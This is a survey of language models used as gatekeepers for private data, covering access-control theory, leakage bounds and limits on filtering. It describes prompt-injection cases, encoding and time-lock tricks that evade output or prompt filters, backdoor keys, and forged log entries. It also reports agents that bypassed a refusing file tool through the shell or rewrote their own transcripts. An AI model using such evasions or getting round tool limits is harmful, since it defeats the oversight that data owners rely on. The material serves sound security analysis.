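# Language models as data gatekeepers: manipulation, leakage and control by the operator

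## What a language-model gatekeeper is and who can attack it

A language-model gatekeeper is a computer system that uses a large language model (LLM) to decide which private data to release to someone who asks for it. An LLM is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The system also includes the ordinary software around the model, such as the login page, the file store, the written instructions and the log. Proposed versions range from a phone assistant that answers an app's request for the owner's location to a server that holds someone's whole archive and answers questions from strangers. This is a new approach to access control, the long-established branch of computer security that deals with who may see what. A gatekeeper can fail because the model judges a request badly, because somebody manipulates the model, or because the party that runs the system uses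 it against the people it should protect.

Gooen (2024), in *LLM-Secured Systems*, combined ideas from several papers and essays into one framework. The proposal starts with a human gatekeeper. Suppose the file-storage company Dropbox sold a premium service, "Legal Data Fiduciary", that assigned each customer a private lawyer to answer requests for the customer's files. If a cousin asks for photographs, the lawyer sends the ones the customer would be comfortable sharing. A prospective employer gets a summary of past jobs without the sensitive parts. In a legal dispute over whether the customer was in Hawaii on a certain date, the lawyer looks for the least evidence that settles the point. If scientists offer money for data about the customer's illness, the lawyer checks their claims, makes sure they dispose of the data afterwards, and asks the customer before sending anything. After every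 release, the customer gets an email listing what was sent, to whom and why.

Gooen then replaces the lawyer with a model. The model would cost far less and work faster, its owner could watch it around the clock, people could test one copy and trust the rest, and its memory would be easy to wipe. But a model doesn't have the lawyer's duty to the client, and it can't lose a licence to practise for selling a client's file, as a lawyer can. Whoever edits its instructions can also change whom it serves.

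The proposal includes a version that a hobbyist could have built with mid-2024 tools. It runs on one server with Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The owner loads photographs, emails, posts and documents, but leaves out passwords and financial records. Retrieval software searches this archive and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Requesters log in through Facebook or Google and type into a chat window. A long prompt with many examples shows the model how the owner would answer various people, and the owner can also train the model further on such examples. The model releases the data, reworks it first, or emails the owner when unsure. The system logs everything, and the model searches the log before answering a returning requester. The prompt can also limit how often that person may come back, such as three short conversations a day in Gooen's example.

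### Fixed rules and what they leave out

Ordinary access control needs no judgement at the moment of the request. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force whose vocabulary is still in use, divides a system into subjects, meaning the users and programs that want access, and objects, meaning the files, devices and programs they want access to. A matrix links the two, and each cell holds the operations that one subject may perform on one object. For the Dropbox customer it might look like this:

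| | Holiday photos | Employment records | Medical file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin | read | none | none |
| Prospective employer | none | read | none |
| Doctor | none | none | read, write |

When a request arrives, code looks up the cell. Systems differ mainly in how they fill in the matrix. *LLMAC* (2026), which proposes that a model make access decisions, describes the usual methods. Under discretionary access control, the owner of each file chooses who may use it. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job, such as nurse, and assigns people to jobs. Attribute-based access control bases the decision on properties of the user, the resource, the action and the surroundings.

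The rule in the middle row is too coarse. It either lets the employer read the employment records or doesn't, but the customer wants the employer to see the dates and job titles without the quarrel that ended one of the jobs. A finer rule could handle this case, but the next case would need another. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) describes writing such rules as complex, costly and error-prone. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more basic reason that rules fall short, which is that access decisions depend on contextual factors that "cannot be exhaustively enumerated". A language model can read a description of a situation that no rule covers, along with the owner's wishes in plain words, and produce a decision.

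Judging whether the decision is right requires a standard. A common one is contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people gave the information. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) describes such a norm using five elements: sender, receiver, subject, attribute (the kind of information) and transmission principle (the condition under which it may flow). For example, a family doctor may send a patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral, but would break the norm by sending the same record to the patient's employer.

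The theory also counts blocked flows as violations. A doctor who betrays a confidence violates privacy, but for Benthall and Cummings, so does any arrangement that leaves patients unable to talk to their doctors about their health. A gatekeeper can therefore err by giving out data it should withhold (wrongful release) or by withholding data it should give (wrongful refusal), so refusing everything does not avoid error. *Kairos* (2026), which concerns monitors for software agents, argues that some error is unavoidable if a monitor can only allow or refuse, because it must decide immediately, with only a partial view of where the data came from and no advance statement of what its user intends. The paper proposes holding an action and settling it later. Gooen's email to the owner does the same for data, but it makes the requester wait.

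Contextual integrity has gaps of its own. Experts have to work out the norms of each new setting by hand, and the theory in its original form deals with one person's data passing whole from sender to receiver. For statistics over many people there is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system outputs. Take two databases $X$ and $X'$ that differ in a single entry. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

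$$\Pr[M(X)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in S]+\delta .$$

The procedure does this by adding random noise, and a smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise and stronger protection. Early theoretical work suggested values such as 0.1, while practitioners have preferred 1 to 8. With $\delta$ at zero, one person's entry can make any given result at most 2.7 times as likely when $\epsilon$ is 1, and at most almost 3,000 times as likely when $\epsilon$ is 8. The method suits questions such as how many patients on a ward have diabetes, but not the cousin's request for one particular person's photographs.

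### Where the model stands

In the most ambitious designs, the model itself decides whether to release data. Groschupp and colleagues built such a system for smartphone permissions. The user writes a short privacy statement once, in any form (one of their examples is "I share location only for the purpose of navigation"). When an app makes a request, the software gives the model the statement, the app's identity, the requested resource and any available context, such as a screenshot or the time of day. The model returns a decision and a reason. The probability it assigns to its output serves as a measure of confidence, and the system can refer doubtful cases to the user. The researchers assume that the surrounding system reports requests faithfully and that apps do not try to trick the model, so their results concern only the model's judgement.

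A model can also filter outgoing text. In *Guarding Your Conversations*, Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) put a small model on the user's own computer, where it rewrites each question to remove identifying details before the question goes to ChatGPT. They run it locally because they do not trust the operator of the cloud service. They acknowledge that models that fit on a home computer are weaker than those in a data centre. The two they use, Microsoft's Phi3.5 and Google's Gemma2, take up 2.2 and 5.4 gigabytes. Running the filter locally means the operator doesn't decide what to remove, but there is a greater risk that the filter will judge badly.

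In a third arrangement, the model answers questions about data without showing the data itself. In one of Gooen's examples, the gatekeeper confirms a suspect's alibi by stating that the suspect was not at the scene of a crime, without revealing where the suspect was. The requester receives a newly written answer instead of a document and cannot check it. The answer can be no more reliable than the records behind it, and Gooen acknowledges that the requester would have to trust the data, the model and its instructions to tell the truth.

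In its most limited role, the model advises code that makes the access decision. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* tested whether Gemini and ChatGPT models could derive the attribute rules behind records of past access. An administrator can check such rules for mistakes before conventional software applies them and any data is released. In the other arrangements, the model's output either is the released data or directly triggers its release.

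### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a test for access-control mechanisms since 1972. Anderson's panel was worried about a person with a legitimate account who sets out to see more than the account allows. Its answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a subject to reach an object against a list of what that subject may do. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

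- It must be tamper-proof, since the verdicts of a monitor that someone can alter are worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, puts this more strictly: people must be able to prove the monitor correct.

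These requirements are hard to meet. Anderson applied them to the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware acted as a kind of monitor by confining each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But whenever a program called the operating system for a service such as input or output, most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Anderson also cautioned that although a successful penetration exercise reveals a flaw, the security of a system remains unknown after a failed one. The same caution applies to every attack test on a language model.

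A language model fails the size requirement because it consists of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can prove what it will output for every input. It is not tamper-proof either, because it takes in the owner's rule and the requester's message as one stretch of text, and the message can override the rule without changing any of those numbers. It partly meets the invocation requirement, since ordinary software can send every request to the model but cannot make the model apply the rule.

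In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this audit on defences for coding agents, which are models that run commands on a programmer's computer. Rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, met none of the three requirements. Training a model to rank instructions by their source partly met the requirement of being hard to bypass, but neither of the other two. Code outside the model did much better. For example, they rated information flow control as non-bypassable, tamper-proof and partly verifiable. In this method, software labels data by sensitivity and origin and blocks the flows that the labels forbid.

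Code outside the model can still leave a gap. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the file tool of Google's Gemini CLI would not write outside its permitted folder, but the model wrote the file through the command shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Another experiment tested products that use a language model to monitor the agent. When the researchers fed in broken replies from the monitor, Claude Code and Codex CLI safely blocked the action in all ten combinations. However, the monitor's input included text that the agent had written. Li and colleagues did not test whether such text could win approval for a harmful action, so they argue that this is a risk but do not demonstrate it. A gatekeeper that decides whether to release data is in a similar position to the monitor, because it reads text that the requester has written.

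For comparison, *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, ordinary code that sits between a model and its tools. Every tool call passes through ARM, which runs as a separate process beyond the model's reach and applies four layers of fixed checks, any of which can refuse the call. As described, this design meets Anderson's requirements, provided the installation leaves no other route to the tools. It protects against the model, but the operator sets some of the checks and can change them.

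Anderson saw this limit too. The reference monitor depends on the system identifying its users correctly and on someone protecting the machines and communication lines. The report also warned that the people who build or maintain a system might leave "trap doors" in it, and concluded that all these people would need security clearances and would have to be of the highest reliability.

### One request, followed through

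A gatekeeper involves four parties. The requester asks for data. The data owner is the person or organization whose wishes the gatekeeper should follow. The data subject is the person the data describes, often someone other than the owner, since a mailbox, for example, contains information about other people. The operator runs the system and can change its instructions, model, inputs or logs. The owner and the operator are the same person on Gooen's home server but different parties in the Dropbox version.

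Suppose the prospective employer logs in and asks for the customer's work history. The login has to be secure, because data released to an impostor is a leak even if the model correctly judged what the employer may see. The employer's message then enters the model's input, which creates the first chance of manipulation. Prompt injection is text that is supplied as data but that the model follows as an instruction. It is direct if the requester types it. Next, retrieval software fetches passages from the archive. One of these may contain an indirect injection, which is placed in a document or message by someone else, who doesn't need an account with the gatekeeper.

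In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. SQL injection is an older attack that inserts commands into a database through an ordinary form field. Developers can prevent it completely because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and they can enforce that separation. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token (the next fragment of text), so David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a flaw in which someone with few privileges tricks a privileged program into acting for them.

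A gatekeeper is such a deputy by design, because it has access to a whole archive and talks to strangers. The article describes a simple safeguard from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this would leave a gatekeeper with nothing to decide, because once it had read the employer's message, it would keep only the access that the employer already had. A gatekeeper is exposed to both prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information, which OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, again put first and second in its 2026 list for LLM applications, according to the security company Akamai.

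Even when nobody is attacking it, the model can misjudge what to share. It has to decide whether the months the customer spent in hospital belong in a work history. Mentioning them against the customer's wishes would be a wrongful release. Withholding employment dates that the customer would gladly have confirmed would be a wrongful refusal, and the customer might lose the job without learning why.

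The request and the answer both pass through the operator's machines. At any point the operator could have added an instruction to favour employers who pay, substituted another model, kept a document out of the retrieval step or deleted the log entry. Operator capture means that the gatekeeper serves the operator, or whoever controls the operator, against the people it should protect. In their account of cloud services, Uzor and colleagues list staff who misuse their access, outside hackers, and governments that legally compel disclosure without the user's knowledge. Gooen expected authoritarian governments to exploit such systems.

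Better models do not prevent operator capture, because a model that follows instructions perfectly will also follow altered ones. Protection has to come from running the gatekeeper oneself, from outside institutions, or from hardware such as a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to access. What counts as capture also depends on whom the gatekeeper should protect. In Gooen's scheme, a system that people set up for themselves represents their interests, while one that a third party sets up to watch them must balance their privacy against the need to reveal key facts. The people being watched and the third party are unlikely to agree on the right balance.

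### The proposal's own safeguards

Gooen considered the models of 2024 unsuitable for sensitive, confidential data in most applications, because they failed too often and people could not see how they worked. In the meantime, the proposal recommends low-stakes uses and uses where the model helps a person who already has access, for instance by filtering material for an auditor. It also suggests wrapping the model in other controls, which vary considerably in strength.

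One safeguard is a cap on output, say 20 lines per person per day and 100 lines in total. It would stop someone from copying the whole archive in an afternoon, but it would not protect a diagnosis, which fits on one line.

A stronger suggestion is to add the model to an existing permissions system, where it "can only restrict access further". A manipulated model could then release nothing that the fixed rules would have withheld. It could still wrongly refuse requests, and the original difficulty with fixed rules remains, because the employer still needs a permission for the employment records before the model can trim them.

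The proposal also relies on logs, on the view that many attacks would be easy to spot in a full record. That depends on who can write to the record. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in their most permissive modes. Both products and Gemini CLI also accepted a forged entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a session, in all eight runs of each. Gooen's gatekeeper checks its log before it answers, so a false entry could distort the gatekeeper's next decision as well as mislead the owner. An append-only log outside the gatekeeper's control would prevent this. To protect against tampering by the operator, the log would have to be on a machine that someone else owns.

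## What theory says can and cannot be guaranteed

A log on somebody else's machine lets the data owner discover a bad release only after it has happened. Computer scientists and economists have looked for a limit on leakage that is guaranteed in advance, whatever the requester types. Such limits exist for some narrow designs, where the ordinary code around the model enforces them. For a gatekeeper that takes free-text requests and writes free-text answers, most published results are negative.

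### A model as the trusted third party

In the millionaires' problem, a classic of cryptography, two people want to know which of them is richer without telling each other what they own. If they had a friend they both trusted, each could tell the friend a figure, and the friend would announce who is richer and forget both numbers. Such a friend is hard to find, so cryptographers developed elaborate protocols that don't need one. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable language model can take the friend's place. They call this arrangement a trusted capable model environment.

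The formal setting comes from cryptography. Parties $P_1,\dots,P_n$ hold private inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and want to learn $y=F(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for an agreed function $F$. The answer must be correct, and no party may learn anything about another's input. (This privacy condition can't be met literally when two millionaires compare their wealth, because the poorer one learns that the other has more. Cryptographers usually take it to mean that the parties learn nothing beyond the answer itself.) Each party sends its input to the environment, where the model computes $F$ and returns $y$.

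The two millionaires would agree on four things beforehand:

- a model, such as Google's open model Gemma
- a prompt telling it to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
- an input rule, that A and B are 32-bit integers
- an output rule, that only the words "first" and "second" may leave

The input rule matters as much as the output rule. Each millionaire can submit only a 32-bit integer, which is too small to hold a sentence of instructions, so neither can carry out a prompt injection.

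The environment needs three properties. First, it must be stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one use to the next. Second, the routes by which information enters and leaves must be explicit and fixed, and users must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined open model built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, place it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to wipe its memory. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three properties only partly achievable. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a version of the environment that runs inside trusted execution environments (TEEs).

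Two established cryptographic tools serve a similar purpose. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a function together without pooling their inputs, and a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince others that a statement is true without showing them why.

| | Model environment | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | loosely defined questions about private data | exact functions of several private inputs | exact statements by one party |
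| What users rely on | the model's ability and the environment's isolation | mathematical assumptions, or parties not colluding | the mathematics of the proof |
| Computing cost | one run of the model | grows with the circuit | grows with the circuit |

The circuit is the function written out as elementary logical operations. If two companies want to count how many customer age groups they share, each can write its groups as a row of ones and zeros, and a small circuit can compare the rows. Cryptography probably takes less computation than a model here, and its guarantee is better. But if two research groups want to know whether they are working on the same problem, nobody can write "these projects compete" as a circuit, whereas a model can read both lists of projects and return a single yes or no.

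Shumailov and colleagues concede that their assurances are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than cryptographic ones. Part of this weakness is permanent, because a request in ordinary language often corresponds to no exact $F$ against which the answer could be proved correct. They also concede that they have replaced one trusted party with another, but argue that users now rely on a model's design and constraints instead of an institution's honesty. That defence works only if somebody can check the constraints, and they report that there is no established standard for who should run such a system.

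### How much an answer can reveal

One part of the guarantee can be proved. If code allows only $k$ different answers, one answer reveals at most $\log_2 k$ bits, however badly the model behaves. This result comes from quantitative information flow, the study of how much a system's outputs reveal about its secrets.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, explain what a leaked bit means in terms of guessing. Let $X$ be the private data, $Y$ what the requester sees, and $U$ any fact depending on $X$ that the requester wants to guess. The maximal leakage is

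$$\mathcal{L}(X\to Y)=\sup_{U}\ \log_2\frac{\Pr[\text{best guess of }U\text{ is right, given }Y]}{\Pr[\text{best guess of }U\text{ is right, without }Y]}\ \le\ \log_2 k .$$

A leak of $\ell$ bits therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most $2^{\ell}$. The measure stays the same if the requester makes several guesses or chooses what to guess only after seeing the answer.

Suppose the second millionaire's fortune is equally likely to be any of $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) values. The first millionaire has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing it. One answer from the environment contains at most one bit, so it can at most double this chance, to 1 in 2.1 billion, even if someone has tampered with the model.

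A series of $q$ answers, each with $k$ possible values, can take $k^q$ forms, so it reveals at most $q\log_2 k$ bits. If the first millionaire may keep entering new figures, each well-chosen figure halves the range of possible fortunes. After 10 answers about 4.2 million candidates remain, and after 32 the first millionaire knows the other's fortune exactly. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) proves that someone who adapts each question to the last answer can learn no more in the end than someone who works through a fixed list. Adapting the questions only makes the learning faster. A gatekeeper that watches for clever patterns of questions can therefore slow a patient requester down, but a firm limit requires a cap on the number of answers.

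Actual leakage is often far below the bound. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a login page that replies "right" or "wrong" to a guess at a random 64-bit password. The reply leaks about $3.5\times10^{-18}$ bits on average, because it is nearly always "wrong". It would leak the full bit only if both replies were equally likely.

For a gatekeeper, $k$ has to count every outcome the requester can tell apart, including refusals, error messages and delays. Issa and colleagues cite an attack on encrypted remote logins that used only the timing of keystrokes to shrink the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about eight bits. The designers had not treated that timing as an output. The bound is almost useless for free text. A line of 80 letters and spaces can take $27^{80}$ forms, which is about 380 bits, so the cap of 20 lines a day in Gooen's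 proposal would allow about 7,600 bits a day.

A count of bits is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a certain disease, and the gatekeeper truthfully answers whether a particular patient has it. A requester who always guessed "no" would already be right 99% of the time, so the answer raises accuracy by only one percentage point. But if the patient has the disease, the answer reveals it. Issa and colleagues assume that the system's designer tolerates a revealing event if it is rare enough, but the patient may not accept that risk.

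### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy protects that patient because its limit, a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, applies to every possible output separately. When $\delta$ is zero, a truthful yes-or-no answer about one patient violates differential privacy for every finite $\epsilon$, because changing that patient's entry can turn "yes" from certain to impossible. Yet the same answer leaks at most one bit. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) proves that differential privacy implies a limit on average leakage, but that the converse does not hold. *Differential Privacy* (Alvim, 2011) reports the same one-way relation for leakage measured by guessing.

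Adding noise to the answer lets it satisfy differential privacy. If the system gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite otherwise, a "yes" is three times as likely for a patient with the disease as for one without it, so $e^{\epsilon}=3$ and $\epsilon$ is about 1.1. The maximal leakage falls from 1 bit to $\log_2 1.5$, or about 0.58 bits. However, a quarter of the answers are now false. A researcher counting cases among many thousands of patients can correct for this because the error rate is known, but a doctor treating one patient can't tell whether that patient's answer is false.

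Unlike a model's judgement, the limit in differential privacy holds regardless of what the requester already knows. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how early attempts to anonymise data removed names and other identifiers, yet researchers could still identify people because certain combinations of the remaining attributes were unique and outside sources supplied the rest. The limit also adds up predictably. Ten answers at $\epsilon=0.1$ stay within a total of 1, so an operator can set a budget and stop answering when it runs out. A model that judges a single answer has no such number to add, and it doesn't know what the requester has read elsewhere.

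The protection of differential privacy has to come from code that adds calibrated noise, because a prompt asking the model to be vague guarantees nothing. Differential privacy also doesn't determine whether it is appropriate to share information with a particular recipient. A hospital may have good reasons to keep its infection rate from a newspaper even if the figure reveals nothing about any one patient.

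### Limits on filtering by meaning

Many systems rely on a second model that checks each answer and blocks it if the content is forbidden. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this semantic censorship and prove that it cannot work with certainty. A requester can tell the model to write its answer in a code that the requester can reverse. If the plain answer is forbidden, the coded one should be too, since the requester can decode it. But a filter without the code can't rule out that any text, however innocent it looks, stands for something forbidden, so to be consistent it must block everything or nothing.

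The proof assumes that the model can apply whatever code the requester describes. Models in 2023 often got this wrong, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run programs to solve the problem, and coding agents now have such tools. The assumption holds for a gatekeeper that takes free-form instructions from strangers and replies in free text, but not for one that has requesters fill in a form. The proof doesn't cover filters that check the request together with the answer, or methods that inspect the model's internal workings. It also concerns only certainty, so it is compatible with a filter that catches 99% of real attempts.

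The same paper cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem matters less here because a gatekeeper mostly releases records rather than programs, and because it strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

A more practical difficulty is that harmless answers can reveal private information when combined. The employer from the Dropbox example might want to know why the customer has a gap in their work history, and ask whether the customer was working elsewhere that spring, studying, travelling or on parental leave. Four answers of "no" point towards illness, although no filter would have blocked any of them. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, an obedient model with only two permitted outputs can give away any text at one bit per answer, which is as fast as the leakage bound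 allows. A nine-digit identity number would take 30 answers. Their argument assumes that each question arrives in a new conversation and that the filter cannot see the others. A gatekeeper that requires logins and keeps a log can connect one person's questions, but it may not detect two people who pool their answers.

Their solution is to permit only a short list of outputs, written in advance with blanks for names and dates, so that people can check every one. Restricting requests in the same way prevents the requester from giving the model instructions. In the extreme case, the model becomes a lookup table, which is secure but much less useful. Shumailov's later model environment also fixes its inputs and outputs in advance.

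In the 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues measured how much harmless-looking answers give away. If a questioner's confidence in the correct forbidden answer rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the leakage is

$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

A rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98 on this measure, using natural logarithms, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02, although both are ninefold. In the experiment, a small model put indirect questions to a larger one to answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, and a safety filter checked both the indirect questions and the replies. On the biology questions, the indirect approach with a Mistral model leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a standard method of tricking the larger model into a forbidden reply. It set off the filter 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the standard method. On the chemistry questions,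 the difference for the same model could have been due to chance. The measure can also be applied to a gatekeeper, but these results can't, because the experiment tested general knowledge rather than private records.

They also designed a defence with a provable limit on leakage. The system returns the real answer with probability $t$ and a blank otherwise, where $t$ is the permitted leakage divided by the most that any answer could leak. If that maximum is 2 and the permitted total is 0.5, a system that answers one question can return a real answer a quarter of the time. To stay within the same total over ten questions, each may leak only 0.05, so the system can return a real answer only one time in 40. This assumes that the answers are independent, as the general bound has a further term for dependence between them. Honest requesters lose the same share of answers, so the defence limits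 wrongful release almost entirely by refusing requests it should have answered. The operator would also need to estimate what requesters already believe and list the forbidden facts, and a list for someone's whole archive is unlikely to be complete.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion from cryptography. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts before a model reads them. It uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

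$$r^{2^t} \bmod n .$$

Anyone who knows the two prime factors of $n$ can take a shortcut, while everyone else is believed to need about $t$ multiplications, one after another. The construction locks a harmful instruction inside the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time can unlock the instruction and follow it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

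Further theorems show that if the model shares a secret key with certain users, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can detect those users' prompts. Output filters can fail even when they run for longer than the model, and filters that reword prompts instead of rejecting them can fail too. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make an untrusted model safe.

The proofs show that filtering fails for some models, and the paper acknowledges that the model it constructs may be contrived. That model searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, which ordinary models don't do. The theorem also requires prompts that can vary widely, as in free text but not in a form with a few fixed choices. Its assumption that the filter is weaker than the model holds when the filter uses less computation than the model, but not when an equally strong model does the checking. The output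 theorem also assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. This assumption is a better fit for harms that depend on what the requester already knows than for a rule such as "never release the phone number", although a model could still release the number in code.

The results are most relevant if the operator is the adversary. A company that trains its own gatekeeper could build in a secret key for favoured requesters. Ball and colleagues do not discuss private archives, but their theorems suggest that a data owner could not rule out such a back door by putting test questions to the gatekeeper and reading its replies.

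### Selling a secret through agents

Kenneth Arrow described an economic version of the gatekeeper problem in 1962. An inventor has to show an idea to an investor to get paid for it, but an investor who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. If sellers instead keep their information secret, *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains, buyers who can't inspect it will offer only an average price, so the sellers of the best information leave the market. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides delegate the negotiation to AI agents inside a TEE.

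In the model, an invention has a value $\omega$ between 0 and 1, known only to the seller. Working alone, the seller can realise a fraction $\alpha_0$ of that value. Once the seller discloses the invention, the buyer can take it without paying, so the seller doesn't disclose it. The seller ends up with $\alpha_0\omega$ and the buyer with zero.

With agents, the buyer gives its agent a budget and the seller gives its agent the invention. The seller's agent shows everything to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either withdraws, it deletes the session. The standard bargaining solution splits the gain from trade equally, which gives the seller a share

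$$\theta=\frac{1+\alpha_0}{2}.$$

Suppose the invention is worth \$500,000 and the seller could make 20% of that alone. Without the agents, the seller gets \$100,000 and the buyer gets nothing. With them, $\theta$ is 0.6, so the seller gets \$300,000 and the buyer gets \$200,000. Both gain because the TEE deletes the agent along with its memory of the invention, which a human investor could not erase. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) cites this as one possible solution to Arrow's problem. It also mentions blood donation as a use for systems that forget, since potential donors may be reluctant to disclose their HIV status.

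Stephenson and colleagues explain why proving selected facts about the invention would not be enough. For example, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, pays, and finds that it is an elephant. The buyer hadn't thought to ask whether it needed water and affection. An agent that sees the whole product would know what to ask. They also point out that just learning that something is possible can help a competitor, and cite the secrecy around nuclear enrichment in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, even the single bit that reveals whether a deal went through could be valuable.

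Since real TEEs have flaws, the model splits the secret among machines from different providers, so that $k$ of them must collude to steal it. Theft doesn't pay if each provider's expected gain is below its expected penalty:

$$(1-p_k)\,\frac{\omega}{k}\le p_k\,C ,$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of detection and $C$ the cost of being caught. With three colluding providers, a 4.4% chance of detection and a cost of \$7.5 billion each, the scheme protects secrets worth up to about \$1 billion. Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". One is that a conspiracy is easier to detect than separate break-ins. Without it, the same formula gives about \$340 million. The calculation also covers only providers who steal for profit. One that hands over a secret under a government order might pay no penalty at all.

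The agents can make mistakes as well. The model adds a random error to the buyer's offer, as likely to be too low as too high. The seller's agent rejects any offer below its share, so half of all deals fail, however small the errors are. When the error is positive, the buyer overpays, but never by more than the budget allows. For errors of up to $2\theta$ in either direction, the buyer's expected payoff falls from $(1-\theta)/2$ to

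$$\frac{6-11\theta}{24}.$$

At $\theta=0.6$, the buyer's payoff falls from 0.2 to $-0.025$, so the buyer would do better not to take part. The errors that cause this loss are larger than the value of the best possible invention. At the same $\theta$, the buyer profits despite errors of up to 0.6 with a budget cap, or 0.4 without one.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the cap and the right to reject preserve most of the gains. That is hard to reconcile with losing half the deals, although a buyer whose agent makes small errors could save many of those deals by telling the agent to bid slightly high. They report that the buyer can tolerate the enormous errors as long as $\theta$ is below 6/11. But the bargaining rule always puts $\theta$ above 1/2, so this result covers only sellers who could realise less than an eleventh of the value on their own.

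A larger gap for a gatekeeper is that the analysis treats errors as accidents. It assumes that they average out to zero and don't depend on how complex the invention is, which Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. The seller writes the description the buyer's agent reads, and could put an injection in it. The resulting errors would all favour the seller. The budget would still cap the buyer's loss on each deal, as an output limit caps a leak, but the calculated payoffs would no longer apply.

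### Capability has to be measured

All these results either hold for any model, because code enforces the limits, or assume how the model behaves. None of them predicts how often a particular model will tell an employer about a hospital stay. Shumailov and colleagues ran one small test of the capability their environment requires. They generated a thousand random graphs, networks of up to 25 points, and asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model from 2024, whether a proposed colouring gave every pair of linked points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were valid, but it approved just 14% of all the valid ones. If approval meant releasing data, most of the errors would have been wrongful refusals. The model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the check.

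That model is long out of date, and colouring graphs has little in common with deciding what a cousin may see. Newer models may do far better on both tasks, but only tests on actual release decisions can show how often they make mistakes.

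## Tests of release decisions with no attacker present

Several research groups have tested how language models decide whether to release data when the requester is honest and nobody has tampered with the input. The models mostly decide as people do when a request is clear-cut. They do much worse when the data someone needs appears alongside data that should stay private. In tests designed to provoke errors of this kind, some models from 2026 make them nearly every time.

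### Smartphone permissions

Groschupp and colleagues compared models' decisions about app permissions with those of 307 smartphone users in the US and UK. Each participant wrote a privacy statement and then decided whether popular apps should have access to their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. This produced 14,682 decisions on 111 requests. For 84 of the requests, participants saw only the app and the permission. The other 27 also described a situation, such as pressing a button to phone a driver. The researchers set an expected answer for 12 of these. The expected answer was to allow six requests that were essential to something the user was trying to do, and to refuse six that had no apparent benefit or were unrelated to the app or the situation.

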